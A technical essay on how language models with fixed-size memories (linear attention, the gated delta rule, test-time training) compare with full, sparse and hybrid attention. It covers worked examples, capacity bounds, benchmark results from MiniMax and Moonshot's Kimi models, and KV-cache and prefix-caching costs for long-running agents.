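Suppose each key and each value is a pair of numbers. Key A is (1, 0) and key B is (0, 1). The model stores a value for each key and later stores a new value for A. In the table, semicolons separate the rows of each matrix. The right-hand column shows the delta rule, a later method that can replace a value.

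| Stored pair | Linear attention | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| A with value (3, 1) | 3 0; 1 0 | 3 0; 1 0 |
| B with value (2, 4) | 3 2; 1 4 | 3 2; 1 4 |
| A with new value (5, 0) | 8 2; 1 4 | 5 2; 0 4 |

A query equal to A returns the first column of the matrix. After the third step, linear attention returns (8, 1), the sum of the old and new values, which is wrong if the new value was meant as a correction. The delta rule returns (5, 0) and leaves B's value intact.

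Qwen3.5-4B, the model in the phone agent that Chen and colleagues tested, uses a gated version of the delta rule in 24 of its 32 layers:

**S_new = α S_old (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ**

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The update has three parts:

- **Fade:** α, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks everything in the memory.
- **Erase:** The term in brackets removes what the memory holds for the key k. With β = 1 it removes all of it, and with β = 0.5 half.
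- **Write:** The last term adds the new value, scaled by β.

The model computes α and β from the current token, so it can learn when to forget and how strongly to write. In the example, β = 0.5 without fading would have left A with (4, 0.5), halfway between the old and new values. An α of 0.9 would have weakened B's value to (1.8, 3.6), even though the new token was unrelated to B. Mamba-2, a widely used state-space model, fades and writes in a similar way but has no erase step.

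The 2 × 2 matrix can store values exactly under two unrelated keys, but not under a third as well. If the model now stores (1, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8) with the delta rule, that key returns the right value, but A returns (2.84, −1.32) instead of (5, 0). The third key overlaps with the other two, so writing to it corrupts their values.

Qwen3.5-4B's fixed-size memory takes up 50.25 MiB per session. Its size and the work needed to update it stay the same however many tokens the model has processed. The size is consistent with 768 matrices of 128 × 128 32-bit numbers, one for each of the 32 heads in each of 24 layers, plus a small buffer for the latest inputs. If so, each matrix could store at most 128 unrelated keys without interference. The model's eight full-attention layers would use the same amount of space to cache only 1,608 tokens.

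### Training the memory during use

The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. If the memory's error on the newest pair is ½‖Sk − v‖², the step changes S by −β(Sk − v)kᵀ, which is the same change that the erase and write steps make together. Test-time training applies this idea to a larger memory by replacing the matrix with a small neural network, whose weights the model keeps training while it reads.

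Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, show that linear attention and the delta rule are special cases of test-time training. Their own method uses part of the language model as the memory:

1. The model reads 1,000 tokens, with a sliding window of 8,000 tokens for recent text.
2. It measures how well it predicted each of them.
3. It adjusts the feed-forward weights in the last quarter of its layers to reduce the error, then reads the next 1,000.

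A second set of feed-forward weights in those layers stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before. The initial training chooses starting weights that will work well after the model has updated them. This makes training 3.4 times slower than with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens.

With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model predicted the next word in books slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and processed a 128,000-token input 2.7 times as fast. But when Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a text of that length, the model found it in 6% of cases, compared with 99% for full attention. For a random identifier, the rates were 3% and 64%.

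A model with only the sliding window found the pass-key in 7% of cases. The window covers 8,000 of the 128,000 tokens, or about 6%, so both models apparently found the key only when it was inside the window. The trained memory contributed nothing measurable to this kind of recall. It could still improve prediction, because most words depend on the subject, the style and the recent text, and very few on an exact string from much earlier in the text.

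Results from 2026 are only partly better. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (October 2026), Cai, Hu and colleagues let all layers share one memory, so an early layer can read what a late layer stored from the preceding text. They trained models with 760 million parameters on texts of 32,000 tokens. All the models except the full-attention one used a sliding window of 4,096 tokens. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. RULER is the retrieval test that several studies of cache compression also used.

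| Model | Loss late in the text | RULER, average of four lengths | RULER at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2.598 | 34.2% | 23.6% |
| Sliding window only | 2.633 | 22.3% | 8.6% |
| Gated delta rule | 2.608 | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| Test-time training, separate memories | 2.582 | 25.7% | 10.4% |
| Test-time training, shared memory | 2.577 | 27.9% | 10.2% |

On average, the shared memory closes nearly half of the gap between the sliding window and full attention. But most of its gain is at the shorter lengths, and at 32,000 tokens it barely beats the window. Cai and colleagues report that beyond 32,000 tokens, retrieval fell to the window's level for every model with a fixed-size memory.

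*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports more encouraging results with a method that calculates a separate learning rate, momentum and rate of forgetting for each token, while still processing each chunk of text in parallel. Earlier methods that process text in large chunks give all tokens in a chunk the same momentum, a term that carries over part of the previous update. With the new method, models of up to 1.3 billion parameters found a pass-key more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those in training. Poor recall is therefore not inevitable at such lengths, but a pass-key is one of the easiest things to remember because it stands out from the surrounding text.

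Other work adds a memory to a finished model. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) turns an existing feed-forward matrix into the memory, and its update has the same form as linear attention. In *Select-TTT* (2026), Wu, Gao and colleagues found that this method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on LongMemEval-S, a test of questions about long chat histories, only from 33.4% to 33.6%. Accuracy rose to 37.8% when they used the answer key to write the relevant passages into the memory more strongly, and fell as low as 29.6% when they wrote the irrelevant passages more strongly.

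Wu and colleagues therefore scale each write by how relevant the passage seems to the user's question, which improved results on two tests. But the model needs the question before it reads the history. A persistent agent can't predict what information it will need in a month, and rereading a year of history for each question would defeat the purpose of the memory. KV cache eviction methods have the same problem.

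### How much can a finite memory hold?

A memory of b bits can be in at most 2^b different states. If a token can take V values, there are Vⁿ possible histories of n tokens. Once Vⁿ is larger than 2^b, at least two different histories must lead to the same state. The model will then behave identically after both, so if a later question has a different answer for each history, the model can't be reliably right about both. This happens when:

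**n > b ÷ log₂ V**

The memory of Qwen3.5-4B holds about 421.5 million bits. The model's vocabulary has 248,320 entries, so a random token carries 17.9 bits. The memory can therefore hold at most about 23.5 million random tokens. Real text is much more predictable, so it takes fewer bits per token. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B had an average loss equivalent to about 4.5 bits per token on books and 3.3 on court opinions. At those rates, a perfectly efficient memory of this size could hold about 94 million tokens of books or 127 million tokens of legal text.

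This limit is generous for a single long document, since a text of a million tokens would use around 1% of the capacity. But an agent that handles 100 tokens per second would reach the limit after 11 to 15 days, so over a year it would have to forget most of the exact text.

The calculation only bounds perfect recall of everything, which an agent rarely needs. An agent can forget the wording of a log file and still remember that the test failed. The limit also applies to any finite disk or cache, not just to new architectures. A summary of 5,000 tokens can hold at most about 90,000 bits, several thousand times fewer than the matrices in Qwen3.5-4B.

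### Recall fails much earlier

In practice, models with fixed-size memories lose exact details long before they run out of bits, as studies by Jelassi and colleagues and by Arora and colleagues showed in 2024. As *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) summarises, models relying on a fixed-size state were worse than attention at copying text exactly and at looking up the value for a given key.

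Afendulev and colleagues examined what the two kinds of memory do in hybrid models. They let a model read a short text and then deleted either its KV cache or its fixed-size state before asking a question. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B:

| Task | Both memories | Fixed-size state only | KV cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a word in a small dictionary | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| Name the item at a given position in a list | 100% | 0% | 98% |
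| Answer in the language requested earlier | 97% | 70% | 1% |
| Keep to a persona described earlier | 69% | 49% | 14% |

Deleting one memory puts the model in a condition it never saw in training, which could explain some of the failures. So another experiment combined the KV cache from one text with the fixed-size state from another. If the first text asked for French and the second for German, the model answered in German with the word from the first text's dictionary. Qwen3.5-4B did this every time, and the larger Falcon-H1-34B did it in about 71% of cases.

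With only its fixed-size state, the model remembered roughly what a text was about. For example, after a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", it was asked whether the list contained "sleep", which it did not. In such tests, the model wrongly said yes 87% of the time for related words, but only 10% of the time for unrelated ones.

The lists had at most ten short items, which take up a negligible part of 421 million bits, so capacity can't explain the 0%. A more likely reason is that the model learned to rely on its full-attention layers for exact recall because they were available throughout training. Afendulev and colleagues note that models without any attention do keep some ability to recall. Their result shows how existing hybrids divide recall between full attention and fixed-size memory, but it is weak evidence about what a fixed-size memory could do with different training.

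The division of work between linear-attention and full-attention layers is less clear than the table suggests. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that the linear-attention layers help form the query that a full-attention layer uses to search the KV cache. They gave Qwen3.5-9B two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. When they copied the output of one group of linear-attention layers from the first prompt into the second, the model answered the first question in 97% to 99% of cases. When they disabled the earliest group, accuracy fell from 100% to 1%. The fixed-size state can therefore hold what the model is currently looking for in the KV cache.

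### A year at 100 tokens per second

An agent that read and wrote 100 tokens per second without a break would handle 3.15 billion tokens in a year. This is a heavy load, as the coding agents in TraceLab added about 64 tokens per second while working and spent most of their time waiting for users.

| What the agent keeps | Size per token | Total after one year |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache of Llama-3-70B | 327,680 bytes | 1.03 PB |
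| KV cache of Qwen3.5-4B's eight full-attention layers | 32,768 bytes | 103 TB |
| Main KV cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 2.8 TB |
| Plain text | about 4 bytes | 13 GB |
| Fixed-size state of Qwen3.5-4B | none | 53 MB |

Storing a petabyte in HBM would take about 5,400 B200 chips for one agent, which is impractical. The 2.8 TB for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would fit in the HBM of ten Rubin chips or on ordinary solid-state disks. A hybrid model's total memory is not fixed in size, as the second row shows. Qwen3.5-4B would need 37 times as much space for the year as DeepSeek's model, which has no linear attention but a much smaller cache.

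Reading the cache is harder than storing it. After a year, DeepSeek's model would have to search about 540 GB of index keys for every token it generated. Two Rubin chips could hold them and read them in 14 milliseconds, fast enough for about 70 tokens per second. The search would also take about 63 trillion operations per token, about 2,000 times as many as multiplying by the model's weights takes.

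If each of the 100 tokens per second needed the full search, searching alone would use 80% of the maximum speed of eight H100s. The real load would be lower, because input tokens skip the upper half of this model. A company might accept that load for a very valuable agent, but it would double in the second year. A fixed-size memory has a clear advantage here, because reading it takes the same time however long the agent has been running.

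Training a model to use a year of context may be the hardest part. DeepSeek trained its model on at most a million tokens at a time, about 2.8 hours of this agent's work. The model would need examples in which a decision depends on something that happened months earlier, and each example could be billions of tokens long. Tandon and colleagues trained their largest model on 164 billion tokens, which would be enough for only 52 year-long examples.

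A fixed-size memory doesn't remove this difficulty. A model with one can process an endless stream without running out of space, but it still has to learn which of today's details will matter next year. Tandon and colleagues tested on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, which this agent would get through in 21 minutes.

### Don't notes and summaries already limit the memory?

An agent that regularly replaces its history with a summary also has a limited active memory. If it restarts from 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000, its cache never exceeds 66 GB with Llama-3-70B or 178 MB with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however long it runs. The essay *From Ultra-Long Context to Lifelong Service* describes how this could work for a coding agent. The current changes and open problems stay in context, failed attempts go into notes, and logs stay in files that the agent can consult. The essay predicts that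 linear attention will win in the long run, but this arrangement works with any model.

The obvious objection is to the third premise, that the agent has no unlimited storage. A 1 TB disk could hold every word this agent reads and writes for 79 years. The premise matters in a mathematical argument about infinite streams, where the notes grow without end, but it hardly restricts a real agent. An unlimited life therefore doesn't by itself require a new architecture.

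McDermott and colleagues reply that stored notes preserve experiences but don't turn them into general knowledge, and that an agent can't reread a lifetime of notes each time it acts. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* adds that retrieved notes have to go back into the context, where attention takes as much computation as before. The points about rereading and attention aren't very strong, because the agent can search its notes and retrieve only short passages.

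The point about general knowledge is stronger, because much of what people learn at work is hard to write down as separate facts. A memory inside the model affects every token without a search. The experiments by Afendulev and colleagues offer some support, since the fixed-size state made the model follow an instruction about language that it could otherwise only repeat. But the texts in those experiments were very short, and a sentence at the top of each new context can also tell an agent which language to use.

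Errors could accumulate in the summaries, because the agent in the example would restart about 17,500 times a year. They could also accumulate in a matrix that the model updates three billion times. Nobody has tested either method over a year.

An agent might also learn by occasionally updating its ordinary weights, without any new kind of attention. Saka tried this in several ways. Updating some of the weights after every 128 tokens improved the predictions of full-attention models by 5% to 8%, but recovered none of the accuracy they lost on eight benchmarks when they no longer had access to the full text. A model trained on written facts recalled only 30% of them, compared with 80% when the facts were in its context, and its score on a mathematics test fell by more than 36 points.

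Training the model to act on a conclusion worked much better. In 100 games, the model asked yes-or-no questions to discover a hidden rule about groups of three numbers. Saka then trained a small set of additional weights so that the model would give the same answers without the rule in its context as with it. After training, the model applied the rule correctly in 83% of cases, compared with 84% when the rule was in its context, and its mathematics score did not change. A hybrid model scored 88% both with the trained weights and with the rule in its context.

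Each game had only one short rule, which would have fitted easily into a note, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could store a year of experience this way. But the method worked in a model with ordinary full attention. If persistent agents need to learn from experience in a way that notes don't allow, they could perhaps combine a short context, files and occasional training, without replacing the KV cache.

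## What happened when model builders replaced full attention?

Most experiments with fixed-size memories use models with a few billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger models that companies sell for agent work. Two Chinese companies have reported results at that scale. MiniMax tried linear attention, returned to full attention and then moved to sparse attention. Moonshot AI used full attention in every layer, then switched about three out of four layers to linear attention.

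### MiniMax's first hybrids

MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule's erase step. Sun, who led pretraining for the later model M2, recalls in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid looked just as good as full attention on the usual tests of the time, such as MMLU (general knowledge), MATH and LongBench. Its weakness became obvious only at a larger scale, in multi-hop reasoning, where a model must find one fact to know which fact to look for next.

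MiniMax then built its own tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But Sun didn't know whether those scores would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other undiscovered weaknesses. Measuring a small difference reliably takes more computation on harder tasks. M1, another model with Lightning Attention, also had serious problems with numerical precision during reinforcement learning.

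MiniMax therefore used full attention in all 62 layers of M2, released in October 2025. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company had found no alternative that reliably matched full attention in reasoning, coding and agent tasks. This design uses a lot of memory. M2 has eight key-value heads per layer. If each uses 128 numbers, as in Llama-3-70B, the cache takes up about 254 KB per token, and a session at the maximum length of 192,000 tokens would need 49 GB.

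Neither Sun nor the technical report's discussion of attention gives scores for the multi-hop weakness, so its size is hard to judge.

### The sliding-window experiment

MiniMax did publish scores for another alternative, sliding-window attention. It took a full-attention model of M2's design, switched some layers to sliding windows, and continued pretraining in several configurations for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table shows scores before and after the models were trained to follow instructions.

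| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| **Before instruction training** | | |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translating into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| **After instruction training** | | |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
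| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| XBench-ds (web research) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The change lowered scores on the longer RULER test and on MTOB, where the model translates a language using reference material in its context. From the first three rows alone, the change would have appeared to cause no loss.

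On the seven agent tests, the model with sliding windows scored 2.1 points lower on average, but it scored higher on two of them. Some of the differences could be due to chance. For example, the GAIA set appears to have 103 questions, so the gap there is two questions. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports a clearer pattern by length, with small differences in both directions below 32,000 tokens and significantly worse results for sliding windows on longer tasks.

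Sun's explanation is that some attention heads learn early in pretraining to look up specific passages anywhere in the text, and later training can hardly move that ability to other heads. MiniMax tried to identify these heads and leave them unchanged, but found it nearly impossible to find them all. If Sun is right, the experiment mainly shows that converting a finished model is hard. A model trained with sliding windows from the start, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, may develop long-range lookup in the layers that can do it.

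The experiment is also weak evidence about linear attention, because a linear-attention layer, unlike a sliding-window layer, keeps a compressed trace of the whole text. *Priming*, a 2026 Amazon paper by Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, compared the two by converting finished Qwen3 models into hybrids, using the same source model, data and settings for each version. Hybrids with a fixed-size state scored at least 5.5% higher, in relative terms, on long-context tests than hybrids with sliding windows, even though the windows used two to four times as much memory.

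Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted pretrained models using less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original pretraining. They first chose the attention layers that a fixed-size state could replace most easily, then trained each new layer to imitate the old one. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, this halved the cache and made decoding up to 2.3 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. On reasoning tests, the hybrid stayed within about 1% of a full-attention version with the same additional training. So conversion can work, although they kept half of the attention layers and MiniMax's model was seven times as large.

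### Sparse attention in M3

In June 2026, MiniMax replaced full attention after all. Its M3 model uses sparse attention, which reads only selected blocks of the cache. Lai and colleagues write that they chose this approach to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. The test model they trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens performed about as well as one with full attention.

This choice fits the problems Sun had described. Every earlier token remains available in its original form, so the model can still look up one fact after another if it selects the right blocks. The cache also works as before, so prefix caching needs little change. The disadvantage is that M3 saves no memory.

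Qwen and LongCat have also built sparse-attention models, which the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists alongside M3. Sparse-attention layers can be combined with recurrent layers, which have a fixed-size state. *Millie 2* (2026) describes running a 177-billion-parameter hybrid of this kind on phones. The model's sparse layers keep every token's key and value, so its cache grows too.

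### Kimi Linear

A few days after MiniMax released M2, Moonshot AI reported the opposite result. Its October 2025 technical report, *Kimi Linear*, describes a hybrid that outperformed full attention on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning, in comparisons the developers call fair. The model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token.

Kimi Linear has one full-attention layer for every three layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). KDA is a version of the gated delta rule with finer control over forgetting. It uses 128 fading rates per head, one for each component of the key, instead of a single rate for the head's whole matrix. Part of the matrix can therefore hold information for a long time while another part loses it within a few tokens.

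Scholak (2025), whose team builds hybrid models, reports in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that Kimi Linear reduces the KV cache by 75% and makes decoding six times as fast at a million tokens. The cache shrinks by 75% because three quarters of the layers have no growing cache. Scholak considers the result important but points out that MiniMax's M2 was about five times as large as Kimi Linear, so the weakness MiniMax saw might still appear in a bigger model.

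### Kimi K3

Moonshot next used KDA in a much larger model, Kimi K3, which it announced in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention with compressed keys and values (multi-head latent attention). Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, used full attention in all 61 layers. K3 accepts about a million tokens.

The table shows agent scores, in percent, from Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The two closed models were the strongest that Moonshot compared with its own model.

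| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (using many tools) | 76.5 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| AutomationBench (business software) | 30.8 | 29.1 | 29.7 |
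| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI acknowledges that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users will notice the gap. On the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's general index, K3 scored 57.1 points, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The next open model scored 51.1.

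The individual rows are less reliable than the overall pattern. Moonshot ran K3 with its own agent program in many of the coding tests, while the other models used different ones. In SWE-Marathon, where K3 has its largest lead, Fable 5 fell back on another model in 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

On BrowseComp, K3 scored 91.2 when the agent summarised its history at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when it kept everything in a million-token window, so the long context was usable but no better than summaries. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across long documents, K3 scored 74.7, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.7 and Fable 5 at 70.0. K3 would probably have scored lower if it were seriously weak at combining facts from a long text.

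### A hybrid's memory still grows

Qwen3.5-4B, the model in the phone agent, is small enough to work out by hand. The fixed-size state of its 24 linear-attention layers and the cache of its eight full-attention layers add up to:

**memory = 50.25 MiB + 32 KiB × tokens**

If all 32 layers used the same full attention, the memory would have no fixed part, but each token would add 128 KiB, four times as much.

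| Tokens | Hybrid | Full attention in all 32 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.17 GiB | 0.5 GiB | 2.9 |
| 32,768 | 1.05 GiB | 4 GiB | 3.8 |
| 262,144 | 8.05 GiB | 32 GiB | 4.0 |
| 1,048,576 | 32.05 GiB | 128 GiB | 4.0 |

The hybrid needs less memory from about 536 tokens onwards, and the saving approaches a limit of a factor of four. With a million tokens, it needs as much memory as the full-attention version does with a quarter of a million. Beyond a few thousand tokens, doubling the context nearly doubles the memory in both. An agent that never shortens its history would therefore still run out of memory on any machine, but after about four times as many tokens.

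K3 follows the same pattern. Its 24 full-attention layers store 27,648 bytes per token, by codepointer's calculation, or 27.6 GB for a million tokens. If all 93 layers used the same kind of attention, they would store 107 GB. The saving is therefore at most a factor of 93 ÷ 24, or about 3.9.

Most of K3's memory reduction comes from multi-head latent attention. Ordinary attention with K3's 96 heads would store 49,152 bytes per token in each layer, and multi-head latent attention cuts this to 1,152, a factor of 43. Replacing layers with KDA reduces memory by a factor of less than four. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has no linear attention, stores about 1/31 as much per token as K3.

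The fixed part of K3's memory is larger than Qwen's. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports 54 MB on each of eight chips, or about 430 MB per session. That matches the size of the 69 layers' matrices if the server stores them as 32-bit numbers. At this precision, K3 uses more memory than a version with full attention in every layer until a session reaches roughly 5,600 tokens. codepointer calculates that this threshold would be 2,900 tokens with 16-bit numbers.

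How a server divides the cache between chips can matter more than the number of KDA layers. Llama-3-70B's eight key-value heads divide evenly among eight chips. Multi-head latent attention stores only one vector per token in each layer, shared by all heads, so under the usual division by head every chip keeps a full copy of the cache. LMSYS instead divides the cache by token position, so each chip holds an eighth of every session's cache.

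Suppose a server has eight chips with 288 GB of memory each. K3's files take up 1.56 TB, which leaves about 93 GB per chip. The server would have room for three sessions of a million tokens each if every chip kept a full copy of the cache, or about 25 if the cache were divided among the chips by position.

### Resuming from an earlier token

Prefix caching is harder in a hybrid. With full attention, a server that has processed 1,000 tokens can return to token 600 by ignoring the last 400 entries in the cache. With a fixed-size state, every token changes the same matrix, partly by fading or erasing what was there, and the server can't reverse those changes. It can return to token 600 only if it saved a copy of the state, called a checkpoint, at that point.

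In an example from Chen and colleagues' phone agent, two prompts share their first 350 tokens. The server can cut the KV cache back to token 350, but if its latest usable checkpoint is at token 300, it has to process 50 shared tokens again. In their recorded sessions, standard checkpoint placement made the server reprocess an average of 111 tokens per step, which took about 0.14 seconds. Saving a checkpoint where one prompt had diverged from the previous one avoided most of this repeated processing, because later prompts tended to diverge nearby.

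Saving a checkpoint for every block of tokens isn't practical in a large model. On each of eight chips, one K3 checkpoint takes up as much memory as the KV cache for about 2,000 tokens. LMCache's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, lists a block size of 768 tokens for this arrangement. At TraceLab's median context of 119,000 tokens, there would be 155 checkpoints, which would take up 8.4 GB per chip, compared with 3.3 GB for the KV cache.

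vLLM (2026) calls prefix caching the hardest part of supporting K3. Its software had used large blocks, of several thousand tokens in some cases, to keep the number of saved states down, and a request could resume only at the end of a block. Two requests could therefore share almost all their text without being able to share any stored work. The new version can save a state partway through a block and match prefixes in smaller units. When a later request resumes from a saved state, it works on its own copy, so the original stays available to others.

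LMSYS keeps only a few checkpoints for each sequence of text and discards the least recently used. When a new request branches off between two checkpoints, the server reprocesses the text from the earlier checkpoint and saves a new one at the branch, assuming that more requests will branch there. This would help when many agents share the same instructions but have different tasks.

Ordinary coding agents are a fairly easy case for prefix caching, since each step usually extends the previous text and the server needs little more than a recent checkpoint. Moonshot reports a cache hit rate above 90% for coding on its own service. K3's rate may be somewhat lower than the 95.7% TraceLab's agents reached with other models, but prefix caching clearly works.

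Editing the history is harder. Leyline's method of cutting an outdated tool result out of the KV cache would not remove the result's traces from a fixed-size state. The server would have to return to a checkpoint before the deleted text and run prefill on everything that followed that text. Moonshot also warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the agent program doesn't send back all of the model's earlier reasoning, which rules out trimming the history by dropping old reasoning.

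Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, creates a related problem. If the large model rejects the fourth token, the server needs the state as it was after the third. Saving K3's state after each of eight tokens would take about 3.5 GB per session, as much as the KV cache for 125,000 tokens. LMSYS instead saves the small inputs to each update and recomputes the accepted steps, which takes about 1/32 of the space. An early version used a slightly different formula for the recomputation. The state gradually became wrong while the output still looked correct, so ordinary testing could easily miss the error.

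Scholak argues that prefix caching often cancels the advantage of efficient attention, because "the memory and compute savings compared to FA [full attention] vanish" once the server has stored the prefix. This is largely true of prefill computation, but not of memory or decode, which are the main limits for long sessions.

### Why did the companies reach different conclusions?

The type of linear attention may partly explain why MiniMax rejected it and Moonshot adopted it. codepointer describes small tests from *Kimi Linear* in which a model had to reverse a sequence, recall the value for a key or keep track of a stack of items. Moonshot's method, KDA, did at least as well as the gated delta rule at every length. Mamba-2, which has no erase step, scored zero on all three tests by 1,024 tokens. MiniMax's Lightning Attention has no erase step either, so it may be weaker than KDA. However,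 these tasks are artificial, and MiniMax hasn't published a comparison with KDA.

The software for serving linear attention also improved. In October 2025, Sun listed three unsolved problems: prefix caching, speculative decoding and storing the state at low precision. By the end of July 2026, public software handled the first two for K3. The third seems to remain unsolved, since LMSYS's figure of 54 MB implies that the state is stored in 32-bit numbers. DeepSeek, by comparison, stores its KV cache in 4 bits.

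The evidence is weakest at K3's scale, which matters most. *Kimi Linear* isolates the effect of attention by comparing versions trained in the same way, but its model has only 48 billion parameters. K3 is 58 times as large, and nobody has trained a version of it with full attention throughout. Moonshot says K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but KDA's share of that gain is unknown because K3 also has new connections between layers, a new expert design and better training data.

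K3's results rule out the strongest reading of MiniMax's experience, that hybrids fail at large scale, but they don't show that a hybrid is the best choice. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses sparse attention and has about a fifth of the parameters, scored higher than K3 on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. However, it came out two months later, and its DeepSWE score was its best of eight, so that comparison doesn't show which design is best either.

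Other developers are adopting Moonshot's design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with 36 KDA layers and 12 full-attention layers, the same 3:1 ratio as Kimi Linear. Its developers trained it on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Their choice suggests confidence in KDA, but it does not provide another comparison with full attention.

### Models without full or sparse attention

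All these hybrids keep some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens. K3 has 24 such layers, the AliceAI model has 12, and Qwen3.5-4B has eight. As of early December 2026, no publicly documented model without full or sparse attention competes with the leading models on agent tasks.

Developers have built attention-free models. Scholak mentions one from October 2025, Brumby-14B, which its developers converted from a Qwen model. With 14 billion parameters, it is far smaller than the models that lead the agent tests, so comparing it with them would reveal little about attention. Nobody has published a model of K3's size with only fixed-size states, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the architecture and how much from a lack of investment.

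Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their designs secret, so one of their models could in principle use a fixed-size state. This is unlikely for at least some Gemini models, because Google charges for Gemini 3.1 Pro's cache storage by the token and the hour, which would make little sense if the cache didn't grow with the number of tokens.
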